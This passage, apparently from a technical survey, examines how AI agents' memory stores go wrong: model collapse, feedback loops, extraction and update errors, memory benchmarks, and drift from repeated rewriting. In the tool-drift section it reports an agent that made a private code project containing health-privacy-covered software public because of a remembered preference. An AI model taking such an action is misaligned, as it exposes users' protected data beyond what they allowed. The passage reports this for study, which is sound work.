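This kind of mathematics is more developed in research on model collapse, in which models get worse when trained on text from earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) identifies three sources of error: finite samples, limits on what a model can represent, and imperfect training. Finite sampling is the main one. If a phrase appears in one of every million sentences and a model writes 100,000 sentences for its successor to learn from, the phrase will probably be missing. A successor trained only on those sentences can't recover it. Rare material disappears first, and eventually the output has little variety.

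In one experiment, each generation of a small language model was trained on text from the previous one, and performance fell. When a random 10% of the original text was mixed in each time, performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of handling the data. One replaces the old data with new synthetic data in every round, and the other keeps the original data and all later rounds. For a simple linear model, the expected error after *n* rounds is

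- *c* × *n* if new data replace the old
- *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) if data accumulate

The constant *c* depends on the noise, the number of input variables and the amount of data per round. The first expression grows without limit, while the second never exceeds *c* × π²/6, or about 1.64*c*. In both cases the old error carries over in full, as it does in the recursion when *r* = 1. The fresh error differs because, when data accumulate, round *n* supplies only 1/*n* of the training data, so its noise adds *c*/*n*² to the squared error.

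Their experiments mostly agreed. Small language models got worse when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but not when the synthetic stories were added to them. Giving the models in the replacement group as much data as the others slowed their decline but didn't stop it, so the advantage didn't come only from having more data. With image generators, the error still rose when data accumulated, but more slowly. The "real" data for the language models were children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so keeping data from outside the loop protected the models whether or not a person wrote it.

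*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a model that estimates a bell curve from a growing, unlabeled mixture of real and synthetic samples. It proves that the estimates converge on the true curve as long as a fixed share of each new batch is real, however small. But convergence slows once more than half of each batch is synthetic, and becomes extremely slow as the synthetic share approaches 100%.

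By contrast, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Position* (2025) finds eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict. Losing a little accuracy compared with training on real data alone is very different from getting worse without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examines networks of models that learn from one another and concludes that the source of the data matters more than whether it is synthetic. A model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if that other model learns from stable sources.

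### When the weights stay fixed

Some of this carries over to an agent's memory store. An agent replaces its data when it rewrites its notes and discards the episodes behind them, and accumulates data when it only appends. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that forbidding rewriting in place produced a gain of 6.8 percentage points on one benchmark, which is some evidence that the distinction matters for text as well.

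But the guarantee of bounded error doesn't carry over to an agent's memory. It depends on training, which averages each round's noise with all the other data. An agent reads only a few entries at a time, and if one of them is false, the thousands it didn't retrieve can't dilute it. The noise in the linear model is also random, so some of it cancels out, but a note with the wrong home city skews every answer that uses it in the same way.

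In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an append-only store. They gave it ten records of an invented company's financial figure, nine of which had the same wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, a language model read eight records chosen at random and answered a question about the figure, and the system added the model's answer to the store. Although the store kept every original record, 173 of 220 runs across five models ended with more than half of the records false. Another 39 ended with less than a third false, and only 8 fell in between.

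Two runs of Gemma 3 27B ended with 7% and 99% of their records false. At the first step, the model read seven false records and one true record in both runs, but it gave the true figure in one run and the false figure in the other.

A recursion with a constant *r* below 1 can't produce such a split, because it has only one plateau. In the experiment, the probability of repeating the falsehood rose with the number of false records the model had read, so the feedback got stronger as false records accumulated. Chen and colleagues could predict each model's rate of failure fairly well from that relationship, but they couldn't explain why some runs recover and others don't. The result also depends on how the system retrieves records. When only one of the ten starting records was false, replacing random retrieval with a search for similar text reduced the failure rate by 50 percentage points.

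Fixed weights offer some protection, because the model's general knowledge doesn't deteriorate as its notes do. In a version of the experiment with 36 real facts, models that had read only false records repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. The weights don't contain most users' personal details, so this protection doesn't extend to them.

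### Correction from outside

Neither the HITS model nor the recursion allows for anyone noticing a mistake. In the HITS model, the text never changes, so no new evidence can arrive and no one can delete a link. The recursion treats all false beliefs alike, although one about the user's employer might cause dozens of further errors and one that the agent never retrieves causes none.

Suppose that outside feedback removes a share *c* of each round's false beliefs before the system uses them. The recursion becomes

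*e*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *c*)(*b* + *r* *e*ₜ)

With *b* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.9, catching 20% of the errors lowers the plateau from 50% to 14%. With *r* = 1.2, errors would otherwise take over completely, but catching 30% of them holds the plateau at 22%. Moderate correction can therefore have a large effect if it catches the kinds of error that spread.

Real agents do get feedback. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes each memory update as a function of the old memory, the input, the agent's action, the environment's response and any reward. For a coding agent, the response might be a failed test that exposes a false note. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), however, studies agents that grade their own remembered episodes or have a closely related model grade them. A misconception that led to a wrong answer can then also lead the grader to give that answer a good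 grade.

Even genuine feedback can reward the wrong memory. When an agent succeeds at a task after reading several entries, a system that learns from outcomes may credit all of them, including an irrelevant one. Yang and colleagues split the expected squared error in an entry's estimated value into two parts, *a*² + *σ*²/*n*, where *n* is the number of retrievals. The bias, *a*, arises when an entry gets credit for the effects of other entries or an easy task. Retrieving the entry more often reduces the second part, which is random noise, but not the bias.

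Corrections also helped more when they came early. Chen and colleagues added 15 records known to be true over the 150 steps. The falsehood took over in 20% of runs when they added these at the start, 33% when they spread them evenly, 40% when they added them at the end, and 47% when they added none. Part of the reason is that adding a true record to a store of *n* records multiplies the false share by *n*/(*n* + 1), which cuts it by about 9% when the store has ten records and by less than 1% when it has 150.

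## Errors in extracting, updating and applying beliefs about users

A user tells an assistant, "Add a vegetarian lasagne to the order, my colleague Tom is coming," and the assistant's memory system stores "User is vegetarian." Outside feedback can keep errors from spreading, but this error produces none because the lasagne arrives as requested and the user has no reason to complain.

The system made its mistake while extracting a belief from the conversation. It can also make mistakes when it updates the entry or applies it to a new task, and it can misapply an entry even if the entry is true by then.

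### What the user said and what the system added

The user said that Tom was coming and that the order needed a vegetarian lasagne. The system could reasonably infer that Tom is vegetarian, though he might avoid meat for some other reason. Instead, it recorded that the user is vegetarian. A further note that the user does yoga would be based on a stereotype, and a note that the user gave up meat in 2019 would be made up.

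Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, sorted claims about users into four types. A grounded claim restates what the user said, and a reasonable one adds a single common-sense inference. A stereotyped claim relies on what people in the user's job or group are supposedly like, and a fabricated one has no basis at all. The researchers gave 12 language models three facts about each of 150 invented users and asked for six pieces of personalised writing, such as a dating profile and a description of the user's apartment. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12, classified the resulting 143,616 claims. A human annotator agreed with 90% of its labels in a sample of 400.

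On average, 26% of the claims were grounded, about a third were reasonable, 10.5% were stereotypes and 31% were fabrications. For every model, stereotypes and fabrications together made up at least 35% of the claims.

Much of this comes from the tasks. Describing an apartment from three facts about its owner's job and hobbies requires invention, and 58% of the claims in that task were stereotypes or fabrications, compared with 27% for birthday gifts. When asked instead to list what they could infer and give their evidence, the models got between 1% and 5% of the inferences wrong, which suggests they could mostly tell a sound inference from a guess when the task required it.

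A memory system can leave blanks, which makes its task easier than writing a dating profile. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu et al., 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories donated by users who had requested their data under European privacy law, and found that 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said. That is much better than the 26% in the writing tasks, but about one entry in six still lacked direct support. The 84% figure also does not measure precision, since a user's statement may be a joke or stop being true a week later.

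Dash and colleagues searched these users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save" and found that only 4% of the entries came from an explicit request for ChatGPT to remember something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same share, 4.64%, for 7,051 memory updates. An entry like "User is vegetarian" would therefore usually appear without a request, and users are unlikely to correct an entry they don't know about.

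### HaluMem

Real conversations don't come with a list of everything a system should have remembered, so they can't be used to measure how much it missed. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) solved this by inventing the users' lives before writing their conversations.

The researchers began with short descriptions of fictional people and expanded each into a profile with a fixed background, current circumstances such as job and health, and six to eight preferences. They planned how the circumstances and preferences would change over the years and turned the changes into events. For each event, they summarized a conversation with an assistant and listed the facts a memory system should extract from it. They then generated the full dialogues, followed by the questions, each linked to the facts that support its answer. Eight annotators checked 700 of the sessions and judged about 96%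 of the items correct.

The finished benchmark covers 20 users and contains 3,467 questions and 14,948 facts to remember, of which 3,122 update earlier facts. Its medium version averages about 160,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per user. The long version pads the same conversations with general knowledge and maths problems until they reach a million tokens, without changing the facts or the questions.

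The dialogues also contain 2,648 distractors, false statements that the assistant makes and the user never confirms. In the lasagne example, the assistant might say, "Since you don't eat meat, I've left out the sausages," and the user might reply "Thanks" without correcting the assistant. A system that stores the remark as a fact about the user saves the assistant's own error to memory.

Each system goes through the sessions in order and is tested after each session. The extraction test compares what the system stored with the list of facts. The updating test checks whether it replaced the old version of a fact with the new one. For question answering, the system retrieves 20 entries and GPT-4o answers from them. GPT-4o also does the scoring.

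Chen and colleagues tested six systems. Mem0-Graph adds links between memories to Mem0, Memobase keeps structured user profiles, and MemOS manages memories much as an operating system manages a computer's resources. Supermemory and Zep both build graphs that connect facts and track time. These are the scores on the medium version:

| System | Facts found | Accuracy of all entries | Distractors ignored | Correct updates | Correct answers |
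|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 54.7% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 35.3% |

Zep has no function for listing the memories from one session, so the researchers couldn't score its extraction.

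The accuracy column covers every entry a system stored. Entries that matched a fact on the list scored much higher, between 86% and 92%. MemOS stored 71,793 entries, of which 26,603 matched nothing on the list. The published percentages imply that these unmatched entries earned only about 14% of the available credit, and that Mem0's earned about the same. Most of the inaccuracy therefore came from entries the systems should have left out, rather than from poor wording of the facts they were supposed to store.

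Memobase ignored the most distractors, which are false statements made by the assistant, but it also missed most of the facts. MemOS found the most facts but stored more than half of the distractors. In the long version, it found even more of the facts (82%) but ignored only 29% of the distractors.

HaluMem shares several authors with the paper that introduced MemOS. The benchmark may reflect their ideas about what a memory system should store, though that doesn't invalidate the result.

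### How a loss at one stage limits the next

A system can't revise a fact that it never stored. Mem0 found 43% of the facts, and it made 25.5% of the updates correctly and missed 74%. It got fewer than 1% of the updates wrong, but Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as caution because it attempted so few. Of the updates they did make, MemOS got less than 1% wrong and Memobase nearly 10%.

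Question-answering scores understate the loss. Mem0 answered 53% of the questions correctly after finding only 43% of the facts, partly because it was more likely to store the important ones. Also, about 24% of the questions ask for something the user never mentioned, and a system that remembers nothing could get all of these right by saying so. On the long version, Mem0 found 3% of the facts and still answered 28% of the questions correctly, so its score is a poor measure of its memory.

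*Route to Remember* (2026) points out that HaluMem asks each question in the session that first makes it answerable, so the scores measure performance on fresh memories. *Route to Remember* adds a test that repeats the questions 20 to 80 sessions later.

Newer systems have improved on some of these figures. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presented MOSAIC, which stores events, personal traits and relationships as a graph. On the medium version, MOSAIC did better than MemOS at finding facts (84% to 74%), ignoring distractors (70% to 45%) and answering questions correctly (73% to 67%). But MemOS made more correct updates (62% to 56%), and MOSAIC made nearly seven times as many wrong ones. On the long version, MOSAIC did better on updates too (83% to 65%).

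Part of MOSAIC's lead may come from its language model. Zhao and colleagues ran it on a Qwen model from February 2026 and copied the other systems' scores from the original HaluMem study. The result on the long version is also hard to interpret, because it combines two separate runs and because MOSAIC stored less than a third as many entries as it did on the medium version, although both versions contain the same facts.

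Other comparisons need similar care. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) describes a system that checks each change to its memory, and reports an extraction F1 score of 69%, which combines the share of facts found with the precision of the matching entries. This is 12 points above Mem0, which the paper treats as the strongest earlier system, but MemOS had already reached 80% in the original study. *NLPG* (2026) lists Memobase with a "memory accuracy" of 92%, but that figure covers only entries that matched the list. The accuracy of everything Memobase stored was 32%.

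### When a belief should change

A month after the dinner, the user asks for a sauce to go with the steak they are grilling for themselves. This is evidence against "User is vegetarian", but most update steps assume that an old entry was once true. The system might write "User was vegetarian but now eats meat", which corrects the user's current diet but adds a false history. It might instead add "User eats steak" and keep both entries, or combine them into "User is vegetarian except when grilling".

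The right response depends on why the two statements disagree. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, tested three kinds of conflict:

- **Dynamic:** something has changed. A vegetarian starts eating fish, and the new entry should replace the old one.
- **Static:** a fact that can't change gets a false rival. The user was born in Turin, and a later conversation gives the birthplace as Milan.
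- **Conditional:** both statements are true in different circumstances. The user eats vegetarian food at home and meat in restaurants.

They simulated 12 users over four years, with an average of 52 sessions and about 204,000 tokens per user. They also added facts about people around the user, such as a friend's job or a relative's preferences, to see whether a system would confuse them with the user's own, as it would if it stored Tom's diet as the user's. Each user's history came with about 124 questions, 91 on dynamic conflicts and about 17 on each of the other types of conflict. The systems answered each question immediately after the session that created the conflict.

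The first four columns below give the share of correct answers. The last column shows how often the first three entries the system retrieved included the one needed for the right answer, averaged over the three kinds of conflict.

| System | Dynamic | Static | Conditional | Average | Right entry retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% | 55% | 67% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% | 49% | 62% |
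| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 71% | 45% | 56% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% | 36% | 44% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% | 36% | 47% |
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% | 28% | 43% |

LangMem, a toolkit for building memory into agents, was the best at following changes and the worst at tracking conditions. A system that readily replaces old entries with new ones could produce this pattern, because it would also replace "vegetarian at home" with "meat in restaurants". Mem0 handled conditions well and changes badly. A-Mem, which stores memories as linked notes, fell between them on changes and did well on conditions. Even the best system got only half the questions about changed facts right, so none of them offers much protection against outdated memories.

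The static scores are harder to judge because MemConflict counts the first statement as true and the later one as false. A system could infer that a person has only one birthplace, but a real user who later mentions Milan might be correcting an earlier mistake, so it would be sensible to ask. A system that accepted the correction would be marked wrong. A separate measure avoids this problem by testing only whether the system detected the contradiction. The best system, A-Mem, detected 25% of them. Memobase answered 42% of the static questions correctly but detected only 7% of the contradictions, so it often seems to have answered correctly without detecting the conflict.

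Every system also handled conflicts worse when the two statements were 20 to 25 sessions apart than when they were 5 to 10 apart, and every system improved when the researchers removed the facts about other people. MemOS again led overall, and again one of the researchers, Zhiyu Li, had also worked on MemOS and HaluMem. The test had about 200 static and 200 conditional questions spread over 12 users, so small differences between systems are not very meaningful.

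MemConflict's users state their changes outright, whereas real users often just start behaving differently. Someone who has started eating meat might ask for directions to a butcher without ever mentioning the change. *PreCoMem* (2026) includes a test of this in which a simulated user behaves consistently for 20 sessions, then shows a change through three or four indirect events in the next session and confirms it with further hints. The system has to decide whether to keep, update or correct its belief about the user.

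A small trial by Sun and colleagues suggests that models rarely correct their inferences about users. The researchers had 12 models maintain profiles of two users over eight rounds of conversation, starting from three facts about each user. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred traits per user. Growth was expected, because the prompt told the models to keep earlier traits. But the researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user later contradicted it. GPT-5.5 inferred in the second round that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle", and kept that trait after the user described going to a big city "for the first time for fun".

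### Facts about the world

An agent also stores facts that don't concern its user, and these can go out of date without anyone mentioning it. Suppose the agent notes that a restaurant's lasagne contains no meat stock. If the restaurant changes the recipe, the agent won't learn of it from conversations with the user, only by checking again.

Agents often answer incorrectly even when every change is in their records. *MemDerive* (2026) tests questions whose answers can be worked out from recorded events, much as the number of free places on a course can be worked out from its bookings and cancellations. Four memory systems answered between 30% and 48% of the questions correctly, while BM25, a standard keyword search over the original records, answered 58%. A model that read the whole history and reasoned about it answered 93%. The records therefore held enough information to answer nearly all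 the questions, but the memory systems failed to preserve or find the parts they needed.

The memory systems answered 73% to 93% of questions correctly when the answer depended on a single event, but 15% to 27% when it depended on ten or more. Storing facts as separate statements works well when one statement answers the question but badly when the system has to combine many.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) found a similar weakness. Its own system, StateMem, scored 0.233, compared with 0.127 for A-Mem and less than 0.03 for both LightMem and MemoryOS. But ordinary semantic search scored 0.205, so most of StateMem's score could be reached without a specialised memory system.

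One remedy is to look for contradictions before storing anything. MOSAIC compares each new statement with the most similar entries in its graph and uses a language model to check whether they conflict. It can then update the old entry, reject the new one or flag both for a person to review. To test this, Zhao and colleagues put 50 errors into medical guidelines on high blood pressure. MOSAIC detected 33 of them, while six other systems detected between one and seven. The other systems ran on GPT-4o, an older model, which may account for part of the gap.

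About 60% of the errors MOSAIC missed involved statements too far apart in the graph for it to compare. This kind of check would also have accepted the original entry about the user's diet, because nothing in the store contradicted it. The user is often the only source for such a fact, so the system has no independent evidence to check it against.

### Right memory, wrong answer

A system can store the right belief, keep it up to date, retrieve it and still answer incorrectly. In the MemConflict test, LangMem retrieved the right entry among its first three results for 78% of the questions about changed facts, but answered only 50% of the questions correctly. For most systems, though, Tao and colleagues found that wrong answers more often came from failing to retrieve the right entry.

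*Conversational Hallucination Drift*, by Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya, bases its four types of failure on this difference: commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. Suppose the user asks what Tom ate at the dinner. In an omission, the model fails to find the entry about the lasagne and reports this. In a confabulation, the entry is in the prompt, but the model answers that he ate risotto. Going by the ordinary meanings of the words, commission would be asserting something that never happened, such as Tom bringing dessert, and distortion would be changing a detail of something that did, such as saying the lasagne was vegan.

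On LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, a system based on the model Qwen3-32B answered 24.9% correctly and failed about 375. Three annotators labelled all 500 questions and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya concluded that better retrieval can reduce omissions but won't fix confabulation, because in those cases the model already has the answer in its context. Their system only matched a commercial memory product based on GPT-3.5, so stronger systems may produce a different ratio of omissions to confabulations. The distinction is still useful for tracing errors, since a confabulated answer can make a correct memory store look faulty.

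### True beliefs in the wrong place

Suppose someone has now fixed the entry to read "User's colleague Tom is vegetarian." This is true, and it will help the next time Tom comes to dinner. It should have no effect when the user asks the agent to order food for a client meeting that Tom isn't attending.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied what happens when agents apply personal preferences too widely. An agent acts by calling tools, which are programs with settings that it has to fill in. In one example, an agent remembers that a user likes to skim novels. When it has to merge a large product catalogue, it sets the tool's validation to "quick" instead of "comprehensive". The agent's memory is accurate, but it wrongly applies a preference about reading novels to checking data.

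The researchers wrote 105 scenarios in seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Each pairs a professional task with five or six memories from the user's private life that reflect one tendency, such as impatience, thrift or a relaxed attitude to risk. For comparison, they ran the same task with no memories and with neutral ones of similar length and detail. They repeated every condition five times and measured the degradation rate, which is the share of a task's critical settings that moved from their no-memory value to a worse one. If the memories worsen two of four critical settings, the rate is 0.5.

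All eight models had higher degradation rates with biased memories (0.38 to 0.83) than with neutral ones (0.05 to 0.12). The neutral results show that extra personal text in the prompt causes little trouble by itself. The harm came mainly from the content of the memories.

These rates come from what Dabas and colleagues call a worst-case test. They had a language model rewrite each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, and kept the most effective version. They don't estimate how often such drift happens to real users. Some of the drift came from wording shared between the memories and the task, as when a memory about travelling in economy class precedes a setting that has "economy" as an option. To remove that influence, they gave each task the memories from a different scenario. The excess over the neutral rate fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1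 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4. Shared wording therefore explains more than half of the effect in GPT-5.4 but only a small part of it in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Real tools have settings of the same kind. The researchers used a language model to scan 6,062 publicly listed tools, and it flagged 608 as vulnerable. They tested 50 flagged tools and 50 unflagged ones, again using memories designed to cause drift. The memories caused drift in 42 of the flagged tools and three of the unflagged ones. In one case, a user's relaxed attitude to risk led the model to make a private code project public, even though the project contained software covered by US health-privacy law.

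Drift persisted when the memories passed through Mem0 and two other memory systems instead of going straight into the prompt. These systems often dropped the circumstances of a preference when they stored it. A remark about one part of the user's life became a general instruction, with nothing to indicate where it didn't apply. "User is vegetarian" lost its context in the same way, because the system left out that the diet was a guest's. Repeated rewriting can remove such details even from an entry that starts out complete.

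In Llama 3.3 70B, stored preferences acted much like explicit instructions. Dabas and colleagues compared the internal activity caused by biased memories with that caused by instructions to behave in the same way, and found that both shifted the model's activity in the same direction. When they shifted it in the opposite direction at the point where the model chose the setting, they restored the correct value in 49 of 66 cases.

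That method requires access to the model's internal workings, so the researchers also tried two simpler defences. In the first, they prompted GPT-5.4 to judge whether each memory was relevant and ignore those that weren't. This lowered its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 it had with neutral memories.

The second was a separate model, Qwen3-8B, that removed irrelevant memories before the agent saw them. It removed every biased memory in the 105 scenarios, where private life and work were unrelated. The researchers then tested it on 50 cases where the connection was real but indirect. For example, one memory recorded that the user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics, which implies vegetarianism and so matters when planning a meal. In these cases the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

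## What repeated rewriting does to a memory

Lam and colleagues illustrate semantic drift with a user who tells an agent, "I like mild spicy food." A later summary reads "likes spicy food", and a summary of that summary reads "loves very spicy food". The agent then suggests wings made with ghost pepper, one of the hottest chillies in the world. The first rewrite drops "mild", and the second can't restore it because the model's input no longer includes what the user said.

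Consolidation carries this risk whenever the model merges or shortens entries and the store keeps only the result. Each round starts from the previous round's output, so after three rounds the store is *g*(*g*(*g*(*M*))), where *g* is the maintenance step and *M* is the initial store. Suppose each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping any given qualifier. The chance that "mild" survives falls to 36% after 20 rewrites (0.95²⁰) and 8% after 50. If the system instead summarized the original conversation each time, every summary would have a 95% chance of keeping the word, regardless of how many came before it.

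### Measuring drift

Lam and colleagues propose a measure of how far a memory has moved:

δ(*M*ₜ, *K*) = 1 − sim(*E*(*M*ₜ), *E*(*K*))

*M*ₜ is the memory after *t* updates, and *K* is the truth. A system can use an unaltered log of its raw observations in place of *K*. *E* is an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. A memory that matches the log therefore scores 0, and the score rises as the two diverge.

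The formula takes little compute, but it can miss the changes that matter most. "User eats peanuts" and "User does not eat peanuts" share most of their words, so an embedding model may place them close together. Losing "sometimes" from "sometimes eats peanuts" may barely change the score. A harmless paraphrase such as "has no problem with groundnuts" could score as more drift than a dropped "not" that could put the user in hospital. The formula also compares the whole memory with the whole log, so one reversed entry among hundreds hardly changes the result. For future tests, Lam and colleagues also suggest having a language model judge how faithful the memory is, which could catch a missing "not" if the judge checks each entry.

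One proposed way to limit drift is to regularly correct the memory against the log. If each rewrite adds at most *ε* of error, then *T* rewrites add at most *T* × *ε*. With a correction every *N* rewrites, the total error never exceeds *N* × *ε* plus whatever error the correction leaves behind, no matter how long the agent runs.

The proof assumes that the correction works, which is the hard part. It also sums the errors, which isn't valid for cosine distance. Ten rewrites that each move the memory by 0.001 in the same direction move it by about 0.1 in total, ten times the sum of 0.01. Measuring the angle instead would fix this, and the conclusion would still hold. Lam and colleagues proposed the framework but ran no experiments on it.

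### Nineteen puzzles

The most detailed experiments on repeated rewriting are in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Dylan Zhang and colleagues, May 2026). Many of them use puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and works out the rule that turns one into the other. Each rule selects certain objects, such as the largest one or everything inside a frame, and changes them, for example by recolouring them. The researchers generated six types of puzzle, which differ in which objects the rule selects. The model answers with a short program, which a computer can check.

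GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. The researchers showed it the same puzzles one at a time, each with a correct solution, and had it update a set of written lessons after each one. After ten passes it solved 10 of the 19, or 52.6%. When it wrote its lessons in one go from all the solutions, it solved 18. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share that GPT-5.4 failed, but the results show that it solved about that share.)

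Every solution the model learned from was correct, so bad examples can't explain its errors. By the end of 190 updates, its memory had shrunk to a single lesson, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. GPT-5.4 then tried a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. With the lesson in its prompt, it looked for a frame and failed all ten test grids, but without the lesson it wrote an eight-line program that passed all ten.

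The fall from 100% to 52.6% comes from a single run and probably exaggerates the damage. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with lessons written in one pass and 55.8% with lessons updated puzzle by puzzle. One-pass consolidation still did better, but it no longer looks harmless.

GPT-5.4's perfect score without memory was also partly luck, as a larger repeat shows. It used the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of ten runs without memory:

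| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one pass | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

If GPT-5.4 had solved the original 19 every time, its average on these 33 without memory would have been at least 79%. The way the researchers chose the puzzles also guarantees the 33 of 33 in the first row and may raise the 58.5% a little. But it can't explain the drop from 55.1% on the first pass to 38.5% on the tenth, which is about three times the typical variation between runs.

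After the first pass, the lessons made GPT-5.4 more reliable on some puzzles but unable to solve others, so the harm was greater than the three-point drop in average accuracy suggests. The model failed all ten attempts at 11 of the puzzles, and it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time to reach that average.

### Where the loss occurs

An update can lose information in three places. The model may leave something out when it first turns an episode into a lesson. Its old lessons may influence how it reads the new episode. Or it may damage an old lesson while editing it. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a stream of solved puzzles, one at a time, and changed what it could see and do at each of 400 updates:

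| What the memory step allowed | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| No memory at all | 38.6% |
| Rewriting old lessons | 43.2% |
| Adding lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Adding and deleting lessons, without editing | 64.0% |
| Adding lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeping the solved puzzles themselves | 76.6% |

The researchers call rewriting in place the most damaging single step, but their figures don't support that ranking. Forbidding it gained 6.8 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs of the rewriting version. Hiding the old lessons then gained another 20 points. When the model can see its old lessons, it can interpret a new puzzle to fit them, so an early misreading affects later lessons. NELL did much the same when it used "persistent cookies" to look for more baked goods. Errors can therefore accumulate even if no entry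 ever changes, as they did in the append-only test with the invented company.

Hiding the old lessons isn't a practical fix, because a model that can't see what it has already written can't avoid repeating it. When GPT-5.4 received eight puzzles per update, it accumulated nearly five times as many entries with the old lessons hidden as with them visible, and eventually overran the context window. Hiding them also lost its advantage, with a score of 56% at step 200 against 58% with them visible. Grouping puzzles means fewer updates, so one bad lesson has fewer chances to influence the next.

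Deletion helped, raising accuracy from 50% to 64%, so a store doesn't have to keep everything to avoid this kind of damage.

Much of the remaining gap, from 70.0% to 76.6%, may reflect the difference between code and prose rather than a loss from the first compression. The 76.6% comes from keeping the solutions as program code. Solved puzzles kept as ordinary prose scored 70.4%, almost the same as the best set of lessons.

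Waiting before consolidating also helped. When the model rewrote its lessons after every 32 puzzles instead of after each one, its final accuracy was 59.0% instead of 43.2%. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, updating in small batches led to scores 17 to 38 points lower than consolidating everything at once.

### How the lessons went wrong

Zhang and colleagues read the lessons and found three recurring faults. One was misgrouping, in which the model combined episodes that didn't belong together. In one run, a lesson about puzzles with frames also included an instruction to find an object outside the frame with the same shape as the one inside, then copy its colour to the centre of the inside object. The model had taken shape matching from a second type of puzzle and marking a cell from a third, and no puzzle in the collection used the combination.

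The model could tell the types apart when it had enough time. When it could choose which solved puzzles to keep, it took 71 steps and 568 puzzles to collect examples of all six types. It often merged different types when it had to write lessons from eight new puzzles at every step.

Lessons also lost the conditions under which they applied, as in the spicy food example. In a lesson from a single puzzle about recolouring the largest object, "max size" became "a derived per-object numeric attribute" over the course of 50 rewrites. A solver reading the final wording would no longer know to look at size.

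The household chores show how such losses affect a whole store. GPT-5.4 wrote ten good lessons in a single pass. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, then rewrote the store 200 times as new episodes arrived. After 20 rounds, the notes still contained specific advice, for example that an agent can use the fridge to cool an object without putting it inside. By the end, 21 of the 38 notes opened with an instruction to "always illuminate targets with the desklamp", although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp.

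The largest of three models that used these notes completed 41 of the 48 tasks with the original ten lessons, 22 with the 200th rewrite, and 19 with no notes. The smallest model improved at first, reaching 35 after 20 rounds, and then fell to 15, the same as its score without notes. A cheap model rewrote the notes, and a stronger one might have done so more carefully.

A rule can also keep the votes it earned after edits have removed what made it useful. ExpeL, a system that keeps a list of rules and counts votes for them, began one run with a specific rule about examining one object with another, such as a lamp, which had 28 votes. After 200 rounds of edits, the entry read "prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which is too general to help with any task. It had 99 votes by then, because each edit added a vote and none reset the count.

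*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) also finds that broad, vaguely worded lessons do more harm than specific ones. Its experiments compare an agent with and without each new lesson. Lessons often helped with similar tasks but caused problems in situations slightly different from the original one, and narrowing their scope fixed many of the harmful ones.

The third fault was overfitting, which happened when the model saw too little variety. After repeated practice on one type of puzzle, it could still solve the exact puzzles it had seen but failed on simple variations. In the household simulation, the agent had a note to put a mug in the cabinet once it was hot, without further checks. That was right in the original episode, but in other tasks of the same kind the mug has to go on a countertop or a shelf.

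Overfitting makes a lesson too narrow, while losing its conditions makes it too broad. A blanket instruction to write more specific or more general notes would therefore fix one fault at the risk of making the other worse. The model has to identify which details of an episode mattered, and a single episode often doesn't contain enough information to tell.

### Agents in charge of their own notes

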